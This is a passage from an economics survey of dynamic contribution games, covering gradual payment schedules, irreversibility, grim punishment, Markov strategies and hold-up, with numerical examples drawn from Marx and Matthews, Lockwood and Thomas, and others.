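next payment = this payment × (1 − λ) / [δ(n − 1)λ].

The fraction must be below 1, because payments that stayed level or grew would soon exceed the cost of the project. This gives a minimum level of patience,

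δ > (1 − λ) / [(n − 1)λ].

For two players with λ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. At δ = 0.9 the fraction is 0.74, so each payment is about a quarter smaller than the last. Each player's payments must add up to 50, so the first is 50 × (1 − 0.74), or 13.0.

| Round | Each player pays | Share of the project paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 26% |
| 2 | 9.6 | 45% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 59% |
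| 5 | 3.9 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 95% |

Following the schedule is worth 7.8 to each player at the start. If A skips round 1, A gets 0.6 × 13.0 = 7.8 from B's contribution and then nothing more. A is therefore indifferent between contributing and skipping. The same is true in every later round, because what remains is always a smaller copy of the original problem.

Here too, a slower schedule makes following the plan strictly better than skipping a payment. If payments start at 10 and fall by a fifth each round, following the plan is worth 7.1 and skipping the first payment is worth 6. After ten rounds, the players have paid 89 percent of the total.

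If A and B could each commit to pay 50 at once, each would gain 10. How close they come to that gain depends on δ.

| δ | First payment | Share paid after ten rounds | Each player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 39% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 84% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 13.0 | 95% | 7.8 |
| 0.99 | 16.3 | 98% | 9.8 |

Just above the threshold the project creeps along and is hardly worth starting. With patient players, almost nothing is lost.

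δ can be high simply because the rounds are close together. Suppose A and B value a benefit one year away at 0.9 of its value today. If they contribute once a year, they take ten years to reach 95 percent. If they contribute monthly, δ is about 0.99, and they reach 98 percent in ten months. Marx and Matthews showed that, in some equilibria, the time to completion shrinks to zero as the rounds get shorter. Many small steps need not take long if the players can see the total and respond quickly.

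Matthews warns against interpreting δ as a measure of patience. A finished bridge or a clean river yields benefits year after year, and more patient people value those future benefits more, so in the example their λ would rise along with their δ. If they were patient enough, each would be willing to pay for the project alone, and there would be no free rider problem. Shorter rounds, by contrast, raise δ without changing the project's value.

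The fund drive doesn't have to last forever. In one of Matthews's interpretations, it ends at a random time and everyone enjoys whatever the group has built by then. A δ of 0.9 would then mean that each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, so the drive lasts ten rounds on average. The schedule above still holds, as long as the players never reach a round they know is the last. Without a jump, a fixed closing date would destroy cooperation because it would create such a round.

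### What can still go wrong

Paying nothing remains a Nash equilibrium outcome in all of these games, because no number of rounds makes it worthwhile for A to fund the whole project alone. Extra rounds add equilibria in which the project is completed, but they don't remove this one. Duffy and colleagues say we cannot tell from theory which equilibrium people will reach, and they ran their experiment partly for that reason.

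Even players who all want to finish must settle on the same schedule. In the running example, each player could pay 10, 20 and 20 over three rounds, or 10 in each of five rounds. If A follows the first schedule and B the second, A pays 20 in round 2 and B pays 10. A sees a shortfall and stops, although neither meant to cheat. An organiser who announces a target for each round could prevent this, but the model doesn't include one.

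Marx and Matthews show that players can essentially complete the project if they have similar preferences and many rounds, and are either patient or able to pay at short intervals. Similarity matters partly because an even split suits only similar players. Suppose there is no jump, and each unit is worth 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B. An even split would cost B 50 for a benefit of 40, so B would not take part. A schedule in which A pays about 71 in total and B about 29 satisfies the underpayment condition at δ = 0.9, but to find it the players must know how much each values the project. The model assumes that they do, though in practice B would have a reason to understate its value.

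With three or more players, a division can also fail because some of them together would have to contribute too much. Matthews proved that players can approach an efficient division only if it lies in the core, meaning that no group could do better by itself, paying for as much of the project as it wanted. Suppose A and B pay for everything, C pays nothing, and A and B together would prefer a smaller project. Before the full project is complete, total contributions reach a level that at least one of them prefers to the final one. That player gains by stopping there, even if A and B would each rather have the full project than none.

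Even large groups, which Hume thought could not complete joint projects, appear able to do so in this model. Suppose a thousand people face a project that costs 100,000, with no jump and no deadline. Each unit contributed is worth 0.002 to each person, or 2 to the whole group. The formula gives a minimum δ of only 0.5, because anyone who skips a payment loses the later contributions of 999 others. At δ = 0.9, each person can pay 44.5 in the first round, which raises 44,500.

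One person's failure to pay lowers that total by 0.1 percent. The other 999 must notice the gap and abandon a project that has yet to deliver most of its value. This is possible in theory because the total is always exactly what people paid. Georgiadis and Powell describe a similar arrangement in which team members work at the ideal rate while the project is exactly on track and drop to a lower rate once it falls behind. They exclude it from their analysis as an artifact of assuming that progress has no random element. If a bad month or an accounting error can also lower the total, players can no longer tell a free rider from bad luck, and a group that punishes every small shortfall will eventually punish one that no free rider caused.

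## Why must the steps be small, and does it help that they cannot be undone?

Sunk contributions protect what a group has built, but they weaken punishment. If A stops paying, B can refuse to pay more but cannot recover earlier payments. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied both effects in a model where each player's cooperation can rise but never fall. They found that irreversibility forces cooperation to rise in steps, which economists call gradualism, and that players can cooperate more if they can undo a little of what they have done.

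### Cooperation that can only rise

In each period, two players simultaneously choose their levels of cooperation. Each can raise their level or keep it the same. A player's payoff in one period is π(x, y), where x is their own level and y is the other player's. The payoff falls as x rises and grows as y rises, so in any single period a player would rather not raise their level. Both players see all past levels and discount future payoffs by δ, and the game has no last period. Full cooperation, written F, is the level that makes the two best off if both choose it.

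The model suits cases where going back is impossible or very expensive. Scrapped fishing boats are hard to replace, and drivers who have converted their cars to unleaded fuel would have to pay to convert them back. The earlier working paper, *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 1999), gives nuclear disarmament as an example. Two countries may both want to get rid of all their weapons, but each would prefer to keep its own after the other has disarmed.

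If the players could lower their levels freely, this would be an ordinary repeated prisoners' dilemma. Patient players could start at F, because each could threaten to go back to zero if the other cheated. Lockwood and Thomas call such threats "sticks". When levels cannot be lowered, players have only "carrots", promised increases that they can withhold. If they planned to go straight to F, they would have no later increases to withhold, so nothing would deter a player from staying at zero.

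Suppose both players plan to be at level x(t) in period t. The best way to cheat in that period is to stay at x(t−1) for good. The other player moves up to x(t) as planned, sees what has happened and goes no higher. The plan is therefore an equilibrium if and only if, in every period,

π(x(t−1), x(t)) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(x(t), x(t)) + δπ(x(t+1), x(t+1)) + δ²π(x(t+2), x(t+2)) + …

The left side is the value of cheating now and receiving the same payoff forever, and the right side is the value of following the plan.

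The players can never reach full cooperation under this condition. Suppose they did, in period T. From then on the plan would give A at most π(F, F) per period, since no level is better for the pair than F. If A stays at x(T−1) instead, B still moves to F and cannot retreat, so A gets π(x(T−1), F) in every period. That is more than π(F, F), because A's own level is lower, so A would skip the last step. The same argument rules out a last step to any other level, so once cooperation begins it must keep rising forever.

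In Marx and Matthews's game, the completion jump gave a player a reason to make the last contribution, but only because that player shared in the jump. Lockwood and Thomas describe a case in which a jump is useless. Each unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 per period and raises the other player's by 1. When a player reaches F = 1, the other's benefit jumps from 1 to 2. Full cooperation would give each of them 1.5. But player A's last step brings the jump only to player B, so A has no reason to take it, and the same is true of B. The players never get more than 0.5 per period, however patient they are. Disarmament would have this form if most of the danger to each country came from the other's last few weapons.

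### How large can each step be?

In the best plan for the players, every step is as large as the inequality allows. A player who skips a step saves its cost from that period on. The player also loses the other's next step, starting one period later. Everything after that cancels out, as it did in the contribution schedules. So in the best plan,

cost of this step = δ × benefit of the other player's next step.

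Let g be the cost to a player of one more unit of that player's own cooperation, divided by the benefit of one more unit from the other. Then, at least for small steps,

next step = (g / δ) × this step.

If g is below δ, the steps can shrink, and the players can approach some final level. If g is above δ, every step has to be larger than the one before, because a player will take a step only if promised that a larger one will follow. The players would eventually have to go past F, so no such plan is an equilibrium.

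Consider first a case that Lockwood and Thomas call linear kinked. Each unit costs a player 2/3 and is worth 1 to the other, up to F = 1, after which more cooperation brings no further benefit. Here g is 2/3 at every level below F. If δ is above 2/3, the best plan has levels of

x(t) = (1 − (g / δ)^t) × F,

which approach F. If δ is 2/3 or lower, the players never begin.

This is the geometric schedule from the contribution game without a deadline, where λ = 0.6 also gave a threshold of 2/3. In that game a player pays for each unit once, and here the player pays every period, but the difference does not matter because, at δ = 0.9 for example, paying 10 once is equivalent to paying 1 in every period from now on. Lockwood and Thomas used this equivalence to strengthen Marx and Matthews's result for two players and no jump. They showed that the geometric schedule is the best symmetric equilibrium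 at every δ above the threshold, and that no equilibrium has any contributions at or below it.

### Why smooth benefits stop short

The result changes when payoffs vary smoothly, with no kink at F. Lockwood and Thomas illustrate this with the payoff π(x, y) = y − x²/2. We can apply it to their disarmament example by letting x be the share of its own arsenal that a country has destroyed and y the share that the other country has destroyed. Giving up the first few weapons barely lowers a country's payoff, and giving up the last few lowers it the most. If both countries destroy everything, each gets 0.5 per period. If only A does, A gets −0.5 and B gets 1.

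When both countries have disarmed to level x, another unit of disarmament lowers a country's payoff by x, and the same step by the other country raises it by 1. So g equals x and rises as the countries disarm. The steps can shrink only while x is below δ, so the best plan levels off at δ, although complete disarmament would be better for both countries.

With δ = 0.8, the countries start by destroying 40 percent of their weapons, then go to 50, 56, 59 and 62 percent, and reach 69 percent in the tenth period. The limit is 80 percent. Small changes in the first step can have large effects. If the countries start at 39.9 percent and make every later step as large as possible, they level off at 76 percent. If they start at 40.01 percent, the steps shrink for a long time but then begin to grow, so the plan fails.

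Cooperation falls short of F for any smooth payoff of this kind. F is the level at which one more unit from both players stops being worthwhile, so the unit's cost equals its benefit there and g is 1, which is more than any δ below 1. Close to F, the players would therefore need ever-larger steps to keep each other cooperating, but there is almost no room left for such steps.

Near the end, each country would gain much less if both finished than it could save by cheating. If both have destroyed 90 percent, destroying the rest would raise each one's payoff from 0.495 to 0.5, a gain of 0.005. A country that keeps its last 10 percent while the other finishes saves 0.095, which is 19 times as much. With only 1 percent left, the saving is 199 times the gain. When the remaining distance shrinks tenfold, the saving also shrinks about tenfold (it is first-order), but the gain shrinks a hundredfold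 (it is second-order). Dividing the last stretch into finer steps therefore does not help.

The next table compares the linear and smooth examples. F is 1 in both, and "share of the gain" is each player's average discounted payoff divided by the payoff that immediate full cooperation would bring.

| δ | Linear: final level | Linear: share of the gain | Smooth: final level | Smooth: share of the gain |
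|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 14% | 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 78% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98% | 0.99 | 99% |

The smooth game never reaches F, yet the players do better in it because the first units in this example cost almost nothing, so the players can begin with a large step. If the first units were expensive, a smooth game would also have a threshold below which nobody starts. But in both games, the loss disappears as δ approaches 1.

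Whether disarmament ends up complete or partial therefore depends on the cost of giving up the last weapons. Suppose the cost is 0.4x² instead of 0.5x². The ratio g is then 0.8x, which reaches only 0.8 when all the weapons are destroyed. Countries with a δ above 0.8 can now get as close as they like to complete disarmament, although they still cannot take a last step.

The working paper applies the same analysis to two firms that have too much capacity after demand falls, where each would like the other to scrap its plant. Suppose each has a capacity of 120 and joint profit is highest at 100 each. If the costs of maintaining and scrapping capacity are small enough to ignore, the formula in Lockwood and Thomas gives a final capacity of 400 / (3 + δ) for each firm. At δ = 0.9 this is 102.6, so the firms make 87 percent of the cut that would maximize their joint profit.

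### Does it help to be able to go back?

A destroyed warhead is hard to rebuild, but many other forms of cooperation, such as a pause in training AI models, are easier to reverse. Lockwood and Thomas extended their model to let a player lower its level of cooperation by up to a fixed percentage each period. This makes cheating more profitable, because the cheater can retreat as well as stand still, but it also makes punishment harsher, because the other player can retreat in response.

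In the linear example, the second effect is always larger when the players are patient enough to cooperate. Suppose each player can undo 10 percent of its level per period and δ is 0.9. If A cheats by cutting its level 10 percent, it immediately saves 2/3 per unit. B cuts its own level by 10 percent from the next period, which loses A 1 per unit, or 0.9 after discounting. Because B's level is at least as high as A's was, A loses more than it saves. The comparison is between δ and g, which also determine whether cooperation can begin.

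Because the threat is stronger, the players can take larger steps. The inequality gives the following results at δ = 0.9.

| Most a player can undo per period | Level in period 1 | Full cooperation reached | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | never | 78% |
| 10% | 0.61 | period 3 | 96% |
| 15% | 0.76 | period 2 | 98% |
| 25% | 1 | period 1 | 100% |

The published article only summarises these findings in its concluding section and refers readers to the working paper for details. The April 1999 version states the result for smooth payoffs as Proposition 5.2 and the result for linear payoffs as Proposition 5.3, and proves both in its appendix.

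For linear payoffs, more reversibility always raises the players' payoffs until they reach the ideal, and even slight reversibility lets the players reach full cooperation in a finite number of periods. For smooth payoffs, Lockwood and Thomas prove only that a small amount of reversibility raises the final level of cooperation and the players' payoffs, provided that some cooperation was possible without it. In both cases, a small amount does not remove gradualism at a given δ. But with any fixed amount, sufficiently patient players can go to F at once. In the linear example at δ = 0.99, being able to undo just over 2 percent per period is enough.

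Reversibility does not make impatient players cooperate. In the linear example the threshold for δ stays at 2/3, whatever share the players can undo.

So irreversibility does not help these players. It stops a partner from backsliding, but it also prevents a player who moves too far ahead of a cheating partner from correcting the mistake. The result depends on both players being able to retreat equally fast and each seeing exactly what the other has done. If only one side could rebuild its weapons, for example, the calculation would be different.

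### Which final outcomes can players reach?

Lockwood and Thomas looked for the best plan in which two identical players do the same thing. A more general question is which final outcomes equilibria can lead to. Gale (2001), in *Monotone games with positive spillovers*, studied a broad class of games in which actions can only rise and each player's increase benefits the others. He assumed that the players don't discount the future, so only the outcome they eventually approach matters.

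According to Matthews's restatement of Gale's main theorem, an outcome is possible if and only if the players can approach it along a path on which nobody, at any point, could do better by going on alone than by accepting the final outcome. A player must therefore never advance so far that the other would rather stop there.

We can use this test to construct a path for the two countries with the smooth payoff. They move in turn, and complete disarmament is worth 0.5 to each.

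1. A destroys 50 percent of its weapons. B now gets 0.5 even if it does nothing, so A cannot safely go further.
2. B destroys 62.5 percent. A's payoff is then 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5.
3. A goes to 69.5 percent, which brings B's payoff back to 0.5.
4. B goes to 74.2 percent, and so on towards 100.

Neither country ever prefers stopping to the final outcome, so they can disarm completely in the limit. Neither loses anything by going slowly, because neither minds waiting.

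With discounting, the countries would fall short again. Matthews proved that no equilibrium of any kind leads to an efficient final outcome if payoffs are smooth, everyone benefits from everyone else's contributions, and δ is below 1. This holds for any number of players, identical or not, and for any order of moves.

With three or more players, an efficient division must also lie in the core, meaning that no group could do better by itself. Matthews gives an example with three players, who each receive a benefit of 2√X from a total contribution of X. One player alone would contribute 1, two together would contribute a total of 4, and all three together would contribute a total of 9.

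Suppose A and B plan to pay 4.5 each towards the full 9, and C plans to pay nothing. A and B would each gain 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 either could gain alone. But if they paid only 2 each, they would each gain 4 − 2 = 2. So on any path to 4.5 each, at least one of them would do better by stopping early.

The players can complete the full project, even approximately, only if each pays between 1 and 5. The rule is less strict for smaller projects. If the final total is 4, C can pay nothing, because A and B have no reason to prefer a smaller total. If it is 6.25, C must pay at least 0.25. Matthews calls the set of outcomes that pass this weaker test the undercore. Here, a group can block an outcome only by contributing less than the plan requires of its members, because players in the actual game can stop early without coordinating.

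Passing the test is necessary but not always enough. Matthews proved that patient players can get as close as they like to any outcome in the undercore if benefits are smooth and show diminishing returns, and no player would ever want to add another unit alone. The three-player example does not quite satisfy the last condition, because each player would be willing to pay for the first unit. As in Marx and Matthews's game, short periods also let the players get close very quickly, in what *Smooth Monotone Contribution Games* (Matthews 2006) calls the "twinkling of the eye".

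### Concessions that strengthen the other side

In these models, a large step is dangerous because the other player can stop and keep the benefit. Compte and Jehiel modelled negotiations with a similar danger, since a concession improves what the other side would get if the talks ended. Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, credits them with the most general demonstration that steps must be gradual.

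In a simple example, A and B are dividing 100, and each begins by demanding all of it. Either can end the talks at any time. An arbitrator then splits the difference between their demands, and each side pays costs of 5. Both expect to agree eventually on 50 each, and neither minds waiting.

Suppose A tries to speed things up by lowering its demand to 60. The arbitrator would now give A 30 and B 70. B would have 65 after costs, which is better than the 50 it expects from an agreement, so B ends the talks. A can safely lower its demand only to 90, where the arbitrator would give B 55, leaving it with exactly 50 after costs. B can then lower its demand to 80, A to 70, B to 60 and A to 50, and B completes the agreement by coming down to 50.

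The more both sides lose by ending the talks, the larger the concessions can be. If arbitration cost each side 25, A could go straight to 50, because B would gain nothing by leaving. If arbitration were free, neither side could safely concede anything.

Compte and Jehiel apply the same idea to contribution games by letting a player walk away and use the money paid so far to build a partial project. A large payment by A makes a useful partial project available to B, who then has less reason to pay for the rest.

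Small steps are not evidence that the steps are irreversible, because gradualism has more than one cause. Lockwood and Thomas mention the tariff cuts that countries negotiated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which were notably gradual even though a country can always raise a tariff again. One explanation, which they attribute to Staiger, is that workers in protected industries have special skills that they may lose when they move to other jobs. After a first round of cuts, fewer workers can return to those industries, so restoring the tariff is less tempting and the next cut becomes possible.

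### Investment in instalments

Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder found the same pattern in a business relationship where only one side invests. A seller spends money on something that benefits a buyer, but no court can check the investment or enforce payment for it. Once the seller has invested, the buyer can keep the benefit without paying. The seller foresees this and invests nothing, which economists call a hold-up problem.

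In Pitchford and Snyder (2004), *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, the seller invests in small instalments, and the buyer repays each one before the seller makes the next. If the buyer fails to pay, the seller stops investing. After each instalment, there is a fixed chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons. The buyer will pay as long as the instalment is no larger than the expected gain from continuing. As the project nears completion, less remains to be gained, so the instalments have to shrink.

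In their numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, and the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending after each instalment. The ideal investment is 1, which yields a net gain of 1. The seller first invests 0.20, then adds instalments of about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04.

| Instalments completed | Total investment | Net gain if the relationship ends there |
|---|---|---|
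| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| No end | approaches 0.81 | approaches 0.99 |

On average, the pair obtains 90 percent of the ideal gain. The buyer gets all of it because the payments only cover the seller's costs. The 10 percent risk of an early end has the same effect here as a δ of 0.9 in the smooth disarmament example, which also yielded 90 percent. The loss approaches zero as the risk does.

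Pitchford and Snyder compare their scheme to contracts that let a buyer order work in stages and stop after any stage if the quality is poor. American governments have used these contracts for projects such as passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing in Baltimore. In a model of venture capital by Neher, which they also discuss, the instalments eventually grow rather than shrink, because the firm's accumulated assets serve as collateral and strengthen the investor's position.

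The scheme relies on the buyer being able to check and repay even tiny instalments at no cost. If every inspection costs a fixed amount, the gains from continuing eventually fall below that amount, so some instalment has to be the last, and the arrangement unravels like Schelling's instalments to the Red Cross. Pitchford and Snyder suggest that even a project with a known end might avoid this if the seller is willing to do the last small piece of work for free.

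## Is the threat to stop contributing believable?

The schedules that complete a large project in small steps depend on grim punishment, in which everyone stops paying for good if the total ever falls short. In the running example, where c* is 20, suppose A and B plan to make five payments of 10 each, but A skips the fifth. The total is then 90. If there is time for a sixth round, the threat requires B to abandon a project that is only 10 short. But paying the 10 would cost B only 5 after B's own share of the benefit, and finishing adds 10, so B would rather pay. A can foresee this and therefore keeps the last 10.

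The threat is weak only near the end. If A skips the fourth payment instead, the gap is 30, which neither player would cover alone. If one pays nothing, the other does best to pay nothing too, so stopping is an equilibrium of the remaining game. The threat is weak when a missed payment leaves a gap smaller than c*. In a project without a completion jump, c* is zero, so this never happens. The problem also disappears if the fifth round really is the last, because B then has no chance to relent.

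Marx and Matthews showed that the players can make the threat believable when they all have the same critical contribution. One way is to have whoever caused a small gap fill it. After A skips the fifth payment, B waits for A to pay the missing 10 in round six. If A expects B to wait, A's best choice is to pay, because the gap is below A's critical contribution too. If B expects A to pay, B's best choice is to wait. A therefore gains nothing by skipping, and at δ = 0.9 the delay reduces A's gain on the last payment from 5 to 4.5.

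This works because, with equal critical contributions, A is willing to close any gap that B is willing to close. Suppose instead that finishing adds 10 for B but nothing for A, so A's critical contribution is 0. Two rounds are left and 17 is still to be paid, 5 by A now and then 12 by B. If B stopped after a lapse, A would pay, because skipping would save A a net 2.5 but lose the 6 that A would get from B's payment. But after a lapse B would face a gap of 17, which is less than B's critical contribution of 20, and would close it alone. A skips the payment of 5 because nobody can make A pay any of that gap later.

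### What the players need to see

Players in Marx and Matthews's model see only the total contributed, which is enough for the arguments so far. When the gap is small, the player who skipped a contribution knows that they are supposed to fill it, and the others only need to know that they didn't skip.

More information can even do harm. Marx and Matthews give a three-player example in which an equilibrium disappears once the players can see who paid what. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose a project costs 80 and each unit contributed is worth 0.5 to every player. The finished project is worth 45 to A and 65 each to B and C, so the critical contributions are 10, 50 and 50. Each player pays 20 in the first of two rounds, and B and C each pay another 10 in the second. A ends with 45 − 20 = 25.

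If A skips round 1 and nobody pays afterwards, the total stays at 40 and A ends with 20, so the threat would deter A. Whether B and C carry it out depends on what they can see.

- If they see only the total, B knows that somebody failed to pay 20 and that it wasn't B. If B suspects C, B leaves the gap of 40 to C, who would be willing to close it. C suspects B and does the same. Nobody pays.
- If they see each payment, both know it was A, and that A will not pay more than 10. They can't both stay out, because either would gain 5 by closing the gap alone. Unless they randomise, the project gets finished and A ends with at least 35.

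So A pays in the first case and skips in the second. If A lapses far less often than the others, it is reasonable for B and C to suspect each other, even though they are mistaken. But they would discover the mistake if they talked. A more reliable fix is for B and C to hold back more of their money, paying 10 first and 20 later. A's lapse then leaves a gap of 60, which is too large for either of them to close alone, so the threat is believable even when everyone can see who paid.

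### Forgiving a lapse

Another objection to grim punishment also applies when the project is far from complete. If A skips the first payment in the earlier plan, where A and B each pay 10, 20 and 20, then B has paid 10 and 90 remains. Under the threat, both now stop contributing. Yet if they split the 90 evenly, each gains 10 from that point on, so B has as much reason as A to propose starting again. If A expects that proposal, A skips the first payment, expecting to pay 45 in total instead of 50.

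Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. Here both would gain by abandoning it together, which economists call renegotiation. Two players can at least resume on terms that take away A's profit, with A paying 50 of the remaining 90 and B paying 40. A larger group that sees only the total contributed doesn't know who should pay the larger share.

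The players can avoid the issue with a plan that punishes nobody. They divide the project into a ladder of goals and make one player responsible for each. If that player doesn't pay, the others wait, and the same player is still responsible for the goal in the next round. In the running example, with δ = 0.9, the following ladder works.

| Goal (total paid) | Responsible player | Payment |
|---|---|---|
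| 11.6 | A | 11.6 |
| 44 | B | 32.4 |
| 80 | A | 36 |
| 100 | B | 20 |

We can work backward from the last payment. B will pay at most c* = 20 to finish the project. That payment is worth 20 to A, half of it from the jump at completion, or 18 when discounted by one round. A will therefore bear a net cost of up to 18 to bring it about, which means paying up to 36. A's payment of 36 is worth 18 to B, or 16.2 when discounted by one round, so B will pay up to 32.4 to bring that about. A would pay up to 29.2 to reach the first goal but needs to pay only 11.6.

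If A skips the first payment, the plan starts a round later, and A's gain falls from 8.8 to 7.9. There is no punishment to renegotiate. An accidental shortfall also delays the project by only one round, whereas under grim punishment it could end the project.

The ladder's weakness is that, at each goal after the first, the responsible player gains exactly nothing from then on and so is indifferent between contributing and stopping. Making those steps smaller would not help, because the players responsible for them would then gain by contributing a round early, out of the planned order. The ladder also takes four rounds and gives the pair a joint gain of 14.6, compared with 16.2 for the three-round schedule of 12, 18 and 20 under grim punishment at the same δ.

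### When players respond only to the total

The ladder is a Markov strategy because each player's payment depends only on the total so far. Economists often consider only such strategies in large, anonymous groups, where nobody tracks who did what. Markov strategies need no threats, but they can make free riding worse than it would be if the players could not see the total.

In *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, Fershtman and Nitzan (1991) analyze a game where people contribute continuously to a lasting good and benefit from it throughout. A player who contributes less now leaves the stock of the good lower, and the others respond by contributing more later. Each player can therefore free ride on the others' future contributions as well as their current ones.

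A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Two players maintain a stock X that shrinks by 20 percent a year, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. An extra unit of stock is worth 1 − X a year to each player, so neither wants X to exceed 1. When a player contributes at a rate of z a year, the last unit costs 12.5z. To hold the stock steady, each must contribute 0.1X a year, so the last unit costs 1.25X.

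A unit contributed by A depreciates by 20 percent a year, and A discounts future benefits by 10 percent a year. If B's payments are fixed in advance, the unit is therefore worth 1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 3.3 years of benefit to A. The stock settles where 1.25X = 3.3(1 − X), which gives X = 0.73.

If both players can observe the stock X, each contributes 0.133 − 0.1X in the equilibrium with linear strategies. An extra unit from A leads B to cut its contribution by 0.1 a year, so A's unit in effect fades by 30 percent a year instead of 20 and is worth only 2.5 years of benefit. The stock settles at 0.67.

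| How B responds to a larger stock | Value of A's unit, in years of benefit | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|
| B pays less | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| B's payments are fixed | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| B pays more | up to 5 | up to 0.80 |
| Efficient plan, counting both players' benefits | 6.7 | 0.84 |

The third row uses the same arithmetic for strategies that Fershtman and Nitzan did not consider, in which a player pays more as the stock grows. (If each player raised payments by more than 0.1 a year per unit of stock, the stock would never settle.) Wirl studied nonlinear strategies of this kind in 1996 and, according to *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012), observed that the game can have many equilibria, of which the linear one is the worst for the players. The pessimistic result therefore depends on how players respond to the total, not just on their being able to see it.

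Dockner and Nishimura, in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion in a game where the cost of each unit doesn't depend on how fast a player pays. Players who see only their own payments contribute nothing. If they see the total, there is an equilibrium in which each extra unit raises the others' later payments by just enough to make it worth its cost, and the total can stay constant at more than one level, including the efficient one. But according to their equation for the total, a small shortfall from the efficient level grows by the interest rate every period, so the players would have to start at that level or hit it exactly.

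Free riding can also produce small steps that serve no purpose. In *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, Kwon (2019) modelled advertising that benefits a whole industry, as when Florida's orange juice campaigns also help importers. Goodwill towards the product fades unpredictably, and firms can pay to restore it. A single firm would top it up immediately whenever it fell below some level. Two identical firms have an equilibrium in which they contribute gradually, because each hopes the other will pay. If the firms differ, this equilibrium no longer exists and at least one of them makes lump-sum payments, which reduces the waste.

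### Does it help if nobody can take money out?

Lockwood and Thomas found that patient players do better if they can partly undo their cooperation. But Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey found that the ability to withdraw can do harm when players use Markov strategies. In their model, people divide their income between private consumption and a lasting public good. In one version, they can take from its stock, as villagers can take wood from a forest. In the other, they can only add to it, as with a bridge, and it shrinks only through wear.

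In an example with two players, δ = 0.9 and a good that hardly wears out, a stock of g is worth 10 ln g to each player per period. The efficient stock is 200, and a player living alone would build 100. If the two players can withdraw from the stock, it can settle anywhere from 18 to 100.

The lowest figure comes from an equilibrium in which the players return the stock to 18 every period. If A adds a unit, it lasts one period and then each player takes half, so A gets back only 0.45 of it after discounting. Adding the unit is worthwhile only if it yields at least 0.55 in the meantime, which it does only while the stock is below about 18. Two players can therefore end up with much less than one would have built alone.

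If nobody can withdraw, the stock settles close to 100. At high levels both players would like to take something out but can't, so each knows that whatever they add will stay. That makes them willing to add more at slightly lower levels too, and this willingness extends step by step down to the level where the stock settles. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) proved that the range of possible outcomes shrinks to a single point as wear approaches zero. The laboratory study *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016) also found smaller stocks when people could withdraw.

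The secure stock of 100 is still inefficient, because it is only half of what the pair should build. When the good wears out, more patient players can get closer to the efficient stock. At 10 percent wear per period, the best equilibrium reaches 69 out of an efficient 105 at δ = 0.9, and 168 out of 183 at δ = 0.99. Larger groups may do better or worse than smaller ones. If players can make withdrawals, with 10 percent wear and δ = 0.9, the stock can settle between 17 and 69 with two players, and between 11 and 92 with ten.

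The two sets of results are compatible because withdrawal has a different effect in each. Lockwood and Thomas's players withdraw in response to cheating, and the threat of this deters cheating. Markov players don't respond to who did what, so the ability to withdraw deters nobody and only makes each player's contribution less secure. A group that can't organise punishment is probably better off making contributions permanent.

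### When silence may mean unwillingness

These players all know each other's costs and what the project is worth to each of them. In practice, a round in which nobody pays may mean that people are waiting or that they will never pay. Battaglini and Palfrey studied this problem in a model where each person knows only their own cost of joining a collective effort. The effort succeeds once enough people have joined, and nobody who has joined can leave.

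If one volunteer is enough and somebody's cost is below the benefit, the group always succeeds eventually. The people with the lowest costs volunteer first, and after each round without a volunteer, people with slightly higher costs become willing to volunteer. But if the group needs more than one volunteer, it may never get enough.

Suppose that two out of three people must join, success is worth 60 to each, and each person's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Nobody has joined yet, and everyone has inferred from this that no cost is below 37. A person whose cost is 37 needs at least one of the others to have a cost below 60. Each of the others has a cost above 60 with probability 40/63, so both do with probability of about 0.40. Joining is therefore worth at most 0.6 × 60, or about 36, which is less than 37. Nobody will go first, so the group stalls here if it hasn't already.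 This can happen even if all three costs are 45, in which case any two people would have joined had they known each other's costs.

Battaglini and Palfrey proved that some risk of getting stuck is unavoidable whenever the group needs more than one person but not everyone. In very large groups, success or failure becomes nearly certain. If the required share of the group falls faster than the cube root of 1/n as the group's size n grows, there are equilibria in which the group succeeds almost at once. If the share falls more slowly, or stays fixed at even 1 percent, the expected gain approaches zero in every equilibrium. To avoid this, the number of people needed must grow less than a hundredfold when the group becomes a thousand times larger.

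The cube root comes from the chance that one person's decision matters. If m people must join and about that many are expected to, this chance is roughly 1/√m. As the required share m/n rises, the group has to include people with higher costs, and the one with the highest cost joins only if that cost is no greater than the chance of making the difference. So m/n can't be much larger than 1/√m, and m therefore can't grow faster than n^(2/3).

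Grim punishment looks less attractive when a shortfall may come from people who would not contribute under any threat.

### Putting an outsider in charge

Players who can't rely on one another's threats can pay someone to hold them to the plan. In *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games*, Cvitanić and Georgiadis (2016) designed a scheme for a team that is paid when its project is finished. Members can see the project's progress but not one another's effort. The scheme leads each member to put in the efficient effort while following a Markov strategy, so no member has to punish another.

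Suppose that A and B share a reward of 100 and discount at 4 percent per year. The project takes 20 units of effort, and working at rate a costs a²/2 per year. Ideally, they would finish in 5.6 years, for a joint gain of 64. Left to themselves, they take 9.8 years and gain 59.

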